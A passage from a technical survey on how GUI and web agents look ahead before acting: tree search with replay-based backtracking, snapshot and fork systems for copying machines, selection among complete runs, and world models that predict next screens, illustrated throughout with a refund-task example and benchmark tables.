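An agent could instead compare candidates at each step and continue from the best. The trouble is getting back. If the agent has no saved state, it has to return to the start and repeat its earlier actions, so returning to depth $d$ (the point after $d$ steps) costs $d$ further actions. Trying three candidates at depth $d$ takes 3 new actions and two returns of $d$ actions each. If the best candidate wasn't the last one tried, the agent needs another $d+1$ actions to reach its result again. Over ten steps,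 the worst case is

$\sum_{d=0}^{9}\left(3 + 2d + (d+1)\right) = 175$

actions, of which 145 are repeats. The repeats are quicker than new actions because the model doesn't have to think about them again. But each one reaches the real site, and each one can go differently from the time before.

### Tree search by reset and replay

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, describe the first tree search shown to improve language-model agents on realistic web tasks. They tested it on WebArena and on VisualWebArena, a companion set of 910 tasks that require the agent to understand images. The search keeps a queue of states to explore and always takes the most promising one next:

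1. The agent goes to the state at the front of the queue, which at first is the current page.
2. A value function scores that state. In the main experiments this is GPT-4o, which receives the task and recent screenshots and decides whether the agent has succeeded (1 point), is on the way to success (0.5) or neither (0). It makes this judgment 20 times, and the score is the average.
3. The agent's own model produces 20 suggestions for the next action. The five most frequent become new branches, and each joins the queue with the score of the page it starts from.
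4. The search repeats these steps until a score passes a set threshold or it has examined 20 states. It looks at most five actions deep.
5. The agent goes to the best state found.

The search delays giving new branches their own scores because scoring them immediately would require more backtracking. To backtrack, the agent returns to the task's starting page and replays every action from there. The browser's Back button would be faster, but it can lose typed text and the position on the page.

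With GPT-4o, search raised success from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena. These scores are very low by current standards, so the experiments on what made the search work are now more useful than the scores. Koh and colleagues ran those experiments on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, with five candidates per step.

| Steps of lookahead | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 24.5% |
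| 1 | 32.0% |
| 2 | 35.0% |
| 3 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 37.0% |

Looking one step ahead produced 7.5 of the 12.5 points gained, so an agent may get much of the benefit without rolling out anything like a full plan, at least on tasks this short.

Scoring mattered about as much as depth. The full search completed 28.5% of tasks when each state was judged once instead of 20 times, and 43.5% when the benchmark's own success check served as the value function. A refund agent has no such check. A value function that doesn't account for the order number will give high scores to every page on the way to refunding order 1034.

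Koh and colleagues also had the agent complete several whole runs and kept the one with the best score, which is the method closest to the one that Savarese and colleagues call impractical. Success levelled off at about 30% after seven runs, below the 32.0% that tree search reached when it examined only five states per search. Whole runs are also more dangerous because the agent has to finish each one, including any purchase or deletion, before the value function can compare them.

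The tree search isn't safe for live use either. Koh and colleagues warn that a deployed version would have to exclude destructive actions, such as placing an order, and suggest using a classifier to stop the search from exploring them. They also say search can require up to 20 times as many model calls.

The search's reset may not fully restore the site. Kerboua and colleagues note that WebArena and VisualWebArena keep changes to a site's records from one task to the next. If the reset only reopens the starting page, anything that a rejected branch added to a basket or comparison list is still there. Later branches would then start from a changed site, which may have hurt the search's scores. WebArena-Pro restores every application before each task, but a search would need the same restoration between branches.

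### WebOperator's safer way back

WebOperator, which Dihan and colleagues released in December 2025, is designed to make live search more efficient and less destructive. Unlike Koh's search, which scores a page after visiting it, WebOperator scores each proposed action before taking it, using a checklist of subgoals that a language model writes at the start of the task. This makes it partly a prediction method. The real rollout starts when the agent takes the best action, and the agent can still return to an earlier page if the new one offers nothing better.

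Suppose it opens order 1034 by mistake, reaches the refund form, and then finds that the best remaining action is back on the order list. It gets there as follows:

1. It looks for a checkpoint, a page that has a different web address from the page before it and looks the same after a refresh. The order list probably qualifies, so the agent can go straight to its address.
2. It opens the checkpoint in a second browser tab and leaves the original tab alone.
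3. It replays any remaining actions needed to reach the target page, such as setting a filter.
4. Along the way, it compares the pages with stored copies from its earlier visit. It checks that the element it needs is still there with the same label and state, and that the surrounding part of the page matches.
5. If everything matches, it continues in the new tab and closes the old one. If anything differs, it closes the new tab and chooses another action.

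WebOperator compares only the part of the page around the element, because an exact comparison would reject a page if only an advertisement had changed. It could therefore miss a change elsewhere on the page, such as a notice that a colleague has already refunded the order.

The second tab uses the same login and reaches the same server as the first, so if the replay includes an action that WebOperator has wrongly classed as safe, the server carries it out again. Trial replay could therefore make this kind of mistake worse, although Dihan and colleagues call it a reliable backup for when the destructive-action tests fail. *Always-On Agents* recommends recording the results of irreversible actions and reusing the record, which avoids sending the request twice.

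When a test marks an action as destructive, WebOperator usually postpones it and explores safe ones first. In the refund example, it would look at other orders and menus before clicking "Submit refund". But the published algorithm can choose a destructive action while safe ones remain if its queue is too long or holds more than one destructive action. The queue's limit in the main tests was only four actions.

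After a destructive action, WebOperator discards every earlier state and makes the current page the root of a new search tree. Once a shop has sent a refund, for example, the stored copy of the order page is out of date, and repeating the steps that led to it could send the money twice. The agent can still explore ways to email the customer, but it can no longer go back and choose a different order to refund instead.

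### How much the search helped

WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, compared with the 19.2% that Koh and colleagues reported with an earlier version of the same model. WebOperator also retrieves examples from past runs, rejects invalid actions before trying them and rewrites the user's instructions, so most of the gap probably doesn't come from safer search. Dihan and colleagues added several of its components one at a time on a set of 155 WebArena tasks, where each task changes the success rate by about 0.65 percentage points.

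| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, one proposal per step | 74 | 47.74% |
| + only offers actions that suit the page | 76 | 49.03% |
| + rejects invalid actions | 83 | 53.55% |
| + several proposals per step | 82 | 52.90% |
| + merges duplicate proposals | 84 | 54.19% |
| + varies the model's input | 85 | 54.84% |
| + simple tree search | 80 | 51.61% |
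| + destructive-action handling and checkpoints | 80 | 51.61% |
| + new rule for choosing the next action | 91 | 58.71% |
| + trial replay in a second tab | 93 | 60.00% |

Simple tree search made the agent slightly worse. The complete search system finished eight more tasks than the best version without search, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Improvements to the basic agent other than search had already added 11 tasks.

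The largest single gain came from the rule for choosing the next action. That rule postpones both destructive actions and declaring the task finished, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from each. Trial replay, the most elaborate part of the system, raised the number of completed tasks by two.

About 40% of WebOperator's successful runs on the full benchmark backtracked at least once. Those runs might still have succeeded without backtracking, since an agent without search can often correct a mistake with further clicks.

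Dihan and colleagues also tested WebOperator on 129 tasks on real websites, where it completed 63.57% and AgentOccam, an agent without tree search, completed 48.84%. The sites included a dictionary, a recipe collection and the paper archive arXiv, where an agent mostly looks things up and can do little damage. On sites whose pages change often, the page comparison may always fail, in which case WebOperator never backtracks and works like an ordinary step-by-step agent with extra overhead.

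### Searches since WebOperator

*Plan-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches over short subplans, such as "Filter results by price", instead of single clicks, which keeps the tree smaller. The paper cites the "irreversible nature of web environments" as a reason to abandon random rollouts, but its search still carries out each chosen subplan on the site before scoring it, so a subplan to submit a refund would send the money. The method completed 39.2% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, a little above two older tree searches and well below WebOperator.

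*STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) keeps a tree of subgoals and uses a language model to predict which alternative is most likely to succeed before trying it. Like WebOperator, it relies on predictions to decide which real actions are worth taking.

Agents that don't use search now have the highest WebArena scores. *OpAgent* (2026) reports 71.6% for a team of specialised models, mostly running on Gemini-3-Pro, with human-written tips for each site. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports 73.6% for a model trained to operate interfaces, compared with 78.2% for people. Stronger models could explain both results, so the results aren't evidence against search. But they suggest that an agent can score well above WebOperator by making better decisions in the first place.

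*BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested a desktop agent whose search backtracks using ordinary clicks and keystrokes. The agent follows one line of action until it gets stuck, then returns to an earlier screen and tries another. It often had to go back several steps because a mistake usually became apparent only later. It tried to backtrack in 35.8% of OSWorld tasks, and 65.5% of its attempts succeeded, taking 2.72 steps on average.

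But backtracking raised the overall score only from 26.3% to 28.2%, a gain of about 7 of the 369 tasks. Returning to a good screen evidently didn't mean that the agent could work out what to do next. Some returns may also have been incomplete. GPT-4o decided whether each one had worked, and a screen can look right even though an underlying file has changed.

### Between irreversible actions, but not across them

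Software testing provides the clearest evidence on where going back works. In *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing*, Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) describe TESSARA, a system that writes test scripts for websites and runs them in a browser. If a step keeps failing, TESSARA goes back to an earlier point and plans a new route from there. The researchers counted how often this let the script continue without a completely new plan.

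| Type of step the system backed out of | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 94 | 90% |
| Links, tabs and menus | 422 | 88% |
| Unsaved changes to a form | 221 | 82% |
| Menus that open when the pointer hovers over them | 165 | 76% |
| Combined steps or complex reasoning | 114 | 52% |
| Submitting or confirming a form | 102 | 41% |

The 41% may overstate how many submissions TESSARA reversed. A script can carry on successfully while the submitted data stays on the server, and some forms, such as a search box, may change nothing. The actions in the other rows aren't perfectly safe either. Some attempts to back out of an unsaved form failed because the site had saved it automatically.

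Live search is therefore possible between irreversible actions. The refund agent can explore the steps before the refund at step 9, and also steps 10 and 11 after it. But Savarese and colleagues are right about full action sequences, because a live search cannot try the refund and then undo it.

Some errors appear only after an irreversible action. In one forum task that Dihan and colleagues describe, the agent filled in a web address, a title and the body of a post, then got a generic server error when it submitted them. The address had caused the error, but exploring before the submission would not have revealed that. The agent kept trying the same thing and failed.

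In the wrong-refund case, by contrast, rolling the plan forward to the review page gives the agent another chance to read the order number, but an agent that checked the number at step 4 would do just as well without searching.

How much the limit matters depends on the task. An agent that only looks up information can search the whole task, and one that fills in a long form can search everything except the final click. A task with a dozen submissions is much harder to search because they break the search into short stretches, and an error that isn't caught before one submission becomes part of the starting state for the next stretch.

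## Rollouts on a copy of the machine

The most serious objection to the claim that GUI agents can't roll out full plans is that an agent could do so on a copy of the computer. A live search stops at an irreversible action because the agent has only one computer to act on. With a copy, the agent could try a plan, keep the copy if the plan worked, and delete it if not. Deleting a file on the copy would leave the original file untouched.

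A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's state, and a fork is a separate running machine started from that copy. An agent needs only snapshots to try plans one at a time, but it needs a fork for each plan to try several at once.

### How to copy a running computer

The copy has to include the memory of every running program, taken at the same moment as the files. If an agent has typed half a letter without saving it, for example, the text exists only in the word processor's memory. As Dong, Du and colleagues explain in *DeltaBox* (2026), a program that keeps running while its files are restored to an earlier version will still have contents in memory that are no longer on the disk.

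The simplest method is to save a whole virtual machine, including its disk, memory, processor state and devices. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes an agent that tries candidate actions on such copies of a desktop. The method works with any software, but running more copies takes a lot more memory. *ENVS* (2026), which searches over live OSWorld machines, caps the number of branches because restoring an earlier state takes substantial resources.

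Most of a copied machine never changes, so faster systems use copy-on-write. At first the copy shares everything with the original. When either machine changes a piece of memory or a file, the system makes a private copy of that piece and leaves the rest shared. If a desktop uses 5 GB of memory and the agent's next few clicks change 50 MB, the copy needs about 50 MB of new memory.

DeltaBox applies this idea to files and program memory. It stores files in a stack of layers, and programs can write only to the top one. To take a snapshot, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To go back, it switches to the recorded stack and adds an empty top layer. For memory, the running program makes a copy-on-write duplicate of itself, which stays frozen as a template. To go back, DeltaBox duplicates the template. It also saves the memory to disk in the background, in case it later has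 to delete the template to free space.

Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on searches for software fixes, where an average step changed 12.2% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the files. A snapshot took 10.83 milliseconds and was made entirely while the agent was waiting for its language model. Restoring a snapshot took 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 milliseconds for E2B, an existing sandbox service, and about 14 seconds for restarting and repeating the earlier commands. Saving and restoring took up 39–51% of the total time with older systems and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

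*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) adds a rule for what happens to the copies afterwards. Its "branch contexts" all start from the same frozen original and work separately. The first to commit applies its changes to the original, and the others become invalid. Only the part that handles files, called BranchFS, has been built so far, and the part that would manage running programs is still a proposal. BranchFS creates a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the directory holds 100 files or 10,000, and commits small changes in under a millisecond. It does not fully isolate branches, because some links inside a branch lead to real files outside it, much like the link that reportedly exposed a live project in the September incident.

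Committing the first copy to finish makes sense for a software fix, because a test suite can confirm the fix works. It is riskier for a GUI agent, because a copy may finish first by skipping a check. Wang and Zheng provide a mode that scores all the copies and commits the best one, but that requires a reliable score.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA that forks a whole container, an isolated group of programs with their own files. The system runs the programs on its own software version of the Linux kernel, so it can copy their state without administrator rights. The tests used chip-design software, which holds gigabytes of data in memory. Saving and reloading a session took 86.5 seconds for one design and 185.7 seconds for a larger one, while forking took 1.03 and 3.01 seconds. Six forks of the smaller session used 12.2 GB of memory after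 each had done some work of its own, compared with 27.9 GB for six reloaded sessions.

### Copies of a graphical desktop

A desktop is harder to copy than a coding session because the software that draws the windows often runs outside the container. *TClone* (Huang, Asch et al., 2026) solves this by running that software inside each copy, so every copy has its own windows, cursor and clipboard. On OSWorld tasks, an agent finished up to 1.9 times as fast with TClone as with KVM, which copies whole virtual machines, and up to 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU, a Linux tool that saves running programs to disk and restores them.

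| System | What it copies | Test workload | Measured time | Timed on graphical desktops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Files and programs | Searches for software fixes | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms to go back | No |
| BranchFS | Files | Small file operations | About 0.3 ms to create a branch | No |
| TimeTravelContainer | Files, programs and internal connections | Chip-design sessions, replayed without a language model | 1.03–3.01 s per fork | No |
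| TClone | Files, programs, internal connections and display | OSWorld tasks and other agent tasks | About 10 s with 16 copies running | Yes |

These times aren't comparable because the workloads differ so much. DeltaBox's 1.86 milliseconds doesn't show that it could rewind a desktop that quickly, because its fast method works only on a program with a single thread and no child processes. One browser workspace in the TClone tests had 168 processes. TimeTravelContainer supports graphics and can fork an Android system, but Guo and colleagues give no timings for either.

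Even so, copying a desktop no longer looks like the main obstacle. With 16 copies running on an ordinary desktop PC, CRIU took more than 50 seconds and TClone took about 10. Xu's agent takes about as long as TClone did to complete a couple of ordinary steps.

Once a plan has worked on a copy, the result has to get back to the user. TClone can replace the original workspace with the chosen copy. If the user has kept working in the original, TClone has to merge it with the copy, and a person may have to settle conflicts between files. Branch contexts avoid conflicts by making the original read-only while copies exist, so the user can't save work there until the agent is done.

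### What stays outside the copy

All four systems copy the state of one computer. Split the full state $s_t$ into the machine $m$ and the outside world $w$, which includes servers, bank accounts and other people. Making $k$ forks gives

$(m, w) \rightarrow (m_1, m_2, \dots, m_k, w)$

There are now $k$ machines but still only one outside world, and any copy with a network connection can change it.

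Copies of a machine can still interfere with each other through a shared login. TClone closes every connection to an outside server when it forks, because a server can't treat two machines as the same end of one connection. Each copy then reconnects with the same browser cookies, so a shop will usually recognise both as the same employee. If one copy adds an item to a basket stored on the server, the item appears in the other copy's basket too. On a site that replaces the login cookie at every visit, one copy could log the other out.

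A snapshot also goes out of date. If an agent takes one at 9:00 and returns to it at 9:20, the screen shows the orders as they stood at 9:00, and a login code sent to the user's phone may have expired. And a copy of the machine can't provide a colleague's answer to a question, which the agent can get only by actually asking.

Designers could stop the copies from changing anything outside themselves. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting the copies' network access, delaying external actions until the agent has chosen a copy, or asking a person for approval. Wang and Zheng leave such delays to future work. But the agent often needs the server's reply to continue. If the system delays the click on "Submit refund", the shop doesn't send a confirmation page, and the rollout ends there unless something can predict the page.

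The objection therefore holds for work that stays on the machine, such as editing a spreadsheet or reorganising folders, because an agent can try the whole plan on a copy, including deletions. The objection mostly fails for work in web applications, because copying the browser doesn't copy the website.

### The refund on two copies

Suppose the agent forks its machine before step 1 of the refund task and works on both copies at once. It can safely do steps 1 to 8 on each, from opening the orders list to reaching the review page. If it opens order 1043 on one copy and 1034 on the other, the review pages will differ, which is a useful warning that it may have opened the wrong order. Copying saves time here but lets the agent look no further ahead than a live search would.

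At step 9, each copy sends a real request to the same shop. If both have order 1043 open, the customer may be refunded twice unless the shop has checks to prevent it. A shop that checks for earlier refunds will reject the second request because the order has already been refunded in full. Some sites also put a one-time code in each form. If the fork happened after the review page loaded, both copies hold the same code, and the shop will accept only one request.

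If one copy has order 1034 open instead of 1043, both refund requests look valid and the shop pays two customers. Suppose a judge then keeps the copy that refunded 1043 and deletes the other. The wrong payment still stands, but the surviving agent has no record of it. This is arguably worse than the same mistake in a single live run, where the history shows which order the agent refunded.

After the real refund, the agent can fork again and try steps 10 and 11, opening the email and typing different versions. Every copy that reaches step 12 sends a real message. So the agent can try ten of the twelve steps on copies, the same ten it could already explore live. It would be safer to choose between the copies at the review page and let only one of them click "Submit refund".

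The agent could try all twelve steps if the shop kept a test version of its site with fake payments and customers. The agent would then have to repeat the steps on the real site, where staff might have changed the order in the meantime.

### Undoing changes on a remote service

Planarian, which a separate team describes, extends snapshots to some remote services. In *PLANARIAN* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues define a "statepoint" as a restorable version of the agent's files and programs, together with the changes it has made on a remote service. The service doesn't need to support snapshots. Every request passes through a proxy, a go-between program that works out how to reverse it. For a database update, the proxy does three things:

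1. It saves the rows that the update is about to change.
2. It carries out the update.
3. It records which rows the update affected.

The database treats these as one transaction, so either all three happen or none do. To return to an earlier state, the proxy reverses the updates, starting with the most recent, and Planarian restores the local files and programs. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, along with a note that the state has changed.

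This added 3% to the completion time of 50 database tasks. In the game Mario, an agent that could return to earlier snapshots scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. Not all of this improvement came from going back, since taking snapshots without ever returning to them also raised the score somewhat, perhaps because the pauses changed the game's timing.

Planarian's prototype can reverse only database operations sent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call outside services. Clicks on a website don't pass through its proxy. The proxy rejects any request it can't reverse, which is safe but means an agent could never use it to send an email. Forked copies can't use a remote service unless the service has its own way of branching, as the databases Neon and Dolt do.

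Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent is using. In a busy shop, restoring the old rows could erase another worker's newer edit. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem when they restored whole files.

### Choosing among complete runs

An agent that can copy the machine can carry out several full plans and keep the best one, an approach Savarese and colleagues call impractical. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests this mainly on OSWorld. Its agent, Agent S3, can write code as well as click. It attempts each task up to ten times, using a separate virtual machine with the same starting state for each attempt.

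A judge then has to pick one run, but a run can contain a hundred screenshots, most of them irrelevant. A model therefore turns each run into a "behaviour narrative". For every action, it compares the screenshots from before and after, with a marker where the pointer clicked and a close-up of the surrounding area, and writes down what changed. The judge receives these notes for all the runs, plus each run's first and last screenshots, and makes a single choice.

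| Complete runs to choose from | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 1 (average for GPT-5) | 62.6% |
| 2 | 64.7% |
| 3 | 66.1% |
| 4 | 68.0% |
| 5 | 66.9% |
| 10 | 69.9% |

Another test with four GPT-5 runs gave 66.5%, so differences of a point or two mean little. The overall rise is still clear, and about half of it had appeared by the third run. Combining five GPT-5 runs with five Claude Opus 4.5 runs gave the best result, 72.6%. Newer agents score higher, but the comparison still shows how much selection improved these models' scores.

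Comparing runs with each other seems to work better than having a judge score each one separately. With ten runs from the smaller GPT-5 Mini, the method completed 60.2% of tasks. With separate scoring, the success rate was 50.4%, barely above the 49.8% average for a single run.

Ten GPT-5 runs cost about $7.20 per task, and the narratives and judging added comparatively little. An average run took about 15 minutes, but the runs can happen in parallel.

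### A good run is easier to produce than to pick

The judge often missed a successful run. The next table covers tests with four runs per task, split evenly among the models listed.

| Source of the four runs | Chosen run succeeded | At least one run succeeded | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 57.0% | 68.2% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 67.7% | 74.3% | 6.6 |
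| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% | 7.5 |
| All four models | 68.4% | 80.5% | 12.1 |

Using all four models produced at least one successful run on the most tasks. But variety helps only if the judge can tell good runs from bad, and the runs it chose did worse than when every run came from Opus 4.5.

GPT-5 ran each of the 361 tasks ten times, with a mix of successes and failures on 159 of them. On those 159, the judge picked a run that OSWorld's scripts scored as successful 78.4% of the time. The published figures imply that a random pick would have succeeded on about 62% of them, and that at least one run succeeded on about 79% of all 361 tasks. By these estimates, the judge achieved a little under half of the improvement over random picking that a perfect judge would have.

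Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then checked the judge's 35 apparent mistakes by hand and decided that in most of them the judge had chosen a valid solution that the scripts had wrongly rejected. This raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. That figure is probably too high, because they describe no similar check of the choices the scripts had accepted, so the review could only raise it.

The 12 remaining mistakes are familiar. In one photo-editing task, the narrative recorded a setting of -17 as 17. A judge relying on narratives like that could easily mix up orders 1034 and 1043. In another task, the agent hid the right spreadsheet rows with code in one run and stopped. In a second run, it didn't notice that its code had worked, so it started again by hand. The judge chose the second run, apparently because its longer narrative sounded reasonable.

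Agents that don't use a GUI also have trouble picking out their correct attempts. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to four attempts at tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt by about 50% on average. The agents got much less of that improvement when they chose among their attempts by judging them, comparing them in pairs or taking a majority vote, and extra attempts sometimes made the result worse.

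Li and colleagues also found that GPT-5 generally did worse as an outside judge than the models did when judging their own attempts. But their measure of self-judgment covers only correct attempts, so a model that approved everything would get a perfect score. In the OSWorld tests, however, a small Qwen3 model averaged 33.3% in single runs, 40.9% when it also wrote the narratives and judged them, and 51.5% when GPT-5 did both jobs. A stronger judge can evidently help a good deal, at least when it compares narratives of what each run did.

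ENVS avoids the problem by using OSWorld's own scripts to select successful runs as training data, but an agent working for a real user has no such scripts.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues say their method needs several independent runs from the same starting state, which virtual machines can provide. On a user's live desktop, the runs could interfere with each other. Even on separate machines, they could still affect each other through a shared email account, cloud storage or shopping basket. The OSWorld tasks that use Google Drive might have shown how serious this problem is, but the researchers left them out of their tests.

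## Rollouts inside a predictive model

An agent working on a copied machine can't see what follows "Submit refund" without sending the refund. A world model, which predicts the next screen or state from the current one and an action, lets the agent try out payments, emails and deletions without consequences, though the predictions may be wrong. Apart from a test version of the shop's site, only a world model could let the refund agent try all twelve steps in advance.

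### How a prediction replaces a trial

An agent with a world model usually works like this at each step:

1. The planner proposes several candidate actions, such as clicking "Submit refund", clicking "Back" or scrolling up.
2. The world model predicts the screen that each action would produce.
3. A judge scores the candidates with the help of the predicted screens.
4. The agent carries out the best candidate for real, takes a new screenshot and starts again.

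The prediction can be written as

$\hat{o}_{t+1} = W(o_t, a_t)$

where $W$ is the world model and the hat marks a prediction. To look further ahead, the planner chooses another action from the predicted screen and $W$ predicts again. Instead of the full state $s_t$, the world model gets only the screenshot $o_t$, sometimes with the task and the earlier steps, so it has to guess at everything else.

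Suppose the agent has order 1034 open by mistake. An accurate prediction for "Submit refund" would be a page confirming a refund of order 1034. That prediction can prevent the mistaken refund only if the world model gets the order number right and the judge compares it with the user's request.

### Text, images and code

The earliest of these systems predict in words. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes WebDreamer, which asks a language model what each action would do to a web page. WebDreamer was competitive with tree search and 4–5 times more efficient. A smaller model trained on 3.1 million artificial web interactions performed about as well as GPT-4o. *R-WoM* (2025) bases its predictions on tutorials retrieved from the web, so the model doesn't have to rely on its memory of how a program works.

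The two systems also score their predictions differently, as *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* explains. WebDreamer simulates several continuations of each candidate, scores each continuation as 1, 0.5 or 0, and averages the scores. R-WoM simulates one continuation per candidate and ranks the candidates against each other.

Other world models predict an image. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, built one for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It writes a short description of what will change, such as a dialog box opening, and then an image editor applies that change to the current screenshot. They argue that desktop software needs this because a single bad edit can ruin a document and the undo command is limited. That is true of a user's live document, but copying the machine works best for office files, so an agent could often try the real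 edit on a copy instead.

Models that predict the next screen as an image have trouble rendering text accurately enough for an agent to tell 1043 from 1034. Guan and colleagues scored the text in their model's predicted screens for readability and accuracy. The model averaged 0.716, compared with 0.307 for an image editor that received only the screenshot and the action.

Code2World avoids this problem by writing the next screen as HTML, the code behind web pages, which a browser then draws. The text is sharp, though the model can still write the wrong words.

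The table shows some of the gains. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the TClone team) tested text predictions in WebShop, a simulated shop that agents operate with typed commands. The Code2World figures come from *WM-R1* (Han and Qian, 2026) and *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

| Type of prediction | Agent and test | Score without predictions | Score with predictions |
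|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 14.5% | 24.0% |
| Text | GPT-4o, WebShop | 19.0% | 26.0% |
| Image | Qwen3-VL-8B, Office tasks | 39.0% | 41.9% |
| Image | GPT-4o, Office tasks | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Code | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidWorld | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Code | Llama-4 Maverick, AndroidWorld | 18.1% | 25.3% |

Guan and colleagues report gains of 8% and 4%, which are relative figures equivalent to 2.9 and 1.6 percentage points. The agent usually did worse with both the written description and the image than with the image alone. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding the description lowered the score from 40.7% to 36.5%, below the 39.2% the agent scored with no predictions.

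A bigger problem with reading the table as evidence for prediction is that the agents in the WebShop and AndroidWorld rows also differed in how they chose actions. The agent without predictions took its own first choice, while the agent with predictions proposed several actions and had a judge pick one. Some of the gain, perhaps most of it, could come from this extra selection step.

### Why simulated runs drift

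A world model that predicts several steps ahead has to base each prediction on the previous one. If it leaves a product off a predicted search page, the agent can't click that product at the next step, and every later prediction describes a shop visit that couldn't have happened.

Huang and colleagues started with a model that predicted the next WebShop page exactly right 79% of the time. If errors were independent, a ten-step simulation would have a little under a 10% chance of being right throughout. They then let agents shop inside the simulation and replayed the resulting commands in WebShop itself. The replayed commands solved between 34.5% and 76% of the tasks that an agent could solve directly in WebShop, depending on the agent.

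That is far better than 10%, because most errors don't affect the task. For example, a missing pair of socks doesn't matter to someone buying a shirt. But a simulation that gets each page right 80% of the time can still lose a quarter to two-thirds of the tasks an agent could have solved.

Predictions are usually graded by word overlap with the real page, which can hide errors that matter to the agent. Huang and colleagues damaged correct pages by removing either products that didn't matter or the one the agent needed. The pages missing irrelevant products scored 0.80 on a standard measure of word overlap, while those missing the needed product scored 0.96, because removing one product changes fewer words. A predicted refund page with two digits swapped in the order number would also score almost perfectly.

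They therefore trained the world model with a different reward, which is highest when a separate agent is as likely to take the recorded next action after seeing the predicted page as after seeing the real one. The share of solvable tasks that succeeded on replay rose from 76% to 84% for GPT-4o, but only from 73% to 74% for GPT-5.

Simulating more than one step ahead with predicted screens seems to bring little or no benefit. Tang and colleagues tested one, two and three steps of simulation on recorded Android tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Simulation raised the share of correct actions above that of the agent's first choice by 2.5 percentage points with one step, 1.8 with two and 1.9 with three. The margins of error overlap, so the extra steps may not have hurt.

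Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* that world models that generate an image of the next screen often produce something close to the current one, even when the real screen changes a great deal. This error, which they call the identity shortcut, became more common as the real changes got bigger, and agents also succeeded less often on steps with bigger changes. If the predicted screen is almost unchanged, a judge may score a useful button as having no effect.

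### What a screenshot leaves out

More training can reduce these errors, but it can't supply information that the world model never receives. Suppose a colleague has already refunded order 1043, but the agent's page hasn't updated. Clicking "Submit refund" will produce an error message instead of a confirmation. The screenshot is the same whether or not the colleague has issued the refund, so a world model that sees only the screenshot must make the same prediction in both cases. If the colleague has already issued the refund one time in ten, even an ideal model that always predicts the more likely result will be wrong one time in ten.

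In WebShop, the world model has to make up a product catalogue whenever the agent searches, then keep the names, prices and options consistent as the agent moves between pages. Giving the model the agent's history helps it account for the agent's own actions, such as adding an item to the basket, but not for stock levels, other people's edits or a rule that the server checks only when someone submits a form.

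To predict the server error in Dihan and colleagues' forum task, a world model would have had to know the forum's private rules.

An agent can sometimes make a safe decision without predicting an action's outcome in detail. For example, it can recognise that "Submit refund" sends money without predicting the shop's confirmation number. *SeerGuard* (2026) uses a world model to make mobile agents safer, whereas most earlier GUI world models were designed to improve task success.

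### A test with true future screens

The results so far don't make clear whether better predictions would help much. Researchers at Oregon State University tested this directly in November 2026 by replacing predictions with the actual outcomes of actions. At each step, the planner proposed three actions. The system copied the virtual machine for each one, carried out the action on the copy and, in some tests, let the agent continue there for one or two more steps. The judge then chose a branch based on the actual screenshots, and the system carried out only that branch's first action on the main machine before repeating the process.

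Fewer than 1% of the states the copies reached differed from those later reached on the main machine, mostly because a web page's colours or advertisements had changed.

The researchers used 360 OSWorld tasks, leaving out nine that needed Google Drive or ran into a website's bot detection. In the first comparison, the agent had no tutorials, and every version used a judge to choose among three proposals, as GTA1 does. The planner and the judge were both Qwen3-VL-32B. The percentages are averages over three runs.

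| What the judge saw | Tasks completed in 15 steps | Tasks completed in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 43.8% | 47.4% |
| WebDreamer's predictions, one step | 41.4% | 47.0% |
| WebDreamer's predictions, two steps | 40.1% | 47.5% |
| R-WoM's predictions, one step | 44.2% | 48.2% |
| R-WoM's predictions, two steps | 44.9% | 49.4% |
| True screens, one step | 44.7% | 46.8% |
| True screens, two steps | 48.0% | 50.6% |

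Seeing one step of the true future made almost no difference. Two steps added 4.2 points with the shorter limit and 3.2 with the longer one. So a perfect world model would have helped here, but not much. Predictions from WebDreamer, which was originally designed for web pages, didn't help at all on these desktop tasks.

In the second comparison, the planner and the judge both had a tutorial for each task. People had checked 110 of the tutorials by following them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other 250 after searching the web. This table shows the results with a limit of 50 steps.

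| What the judge saw besides the tutorial | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| R-WoM's predictions, one step | 40.2% | 54.0% | 71.7% |
| R-WoM's predictions, three steps | 39.3% | 52.3% | 71.4% |
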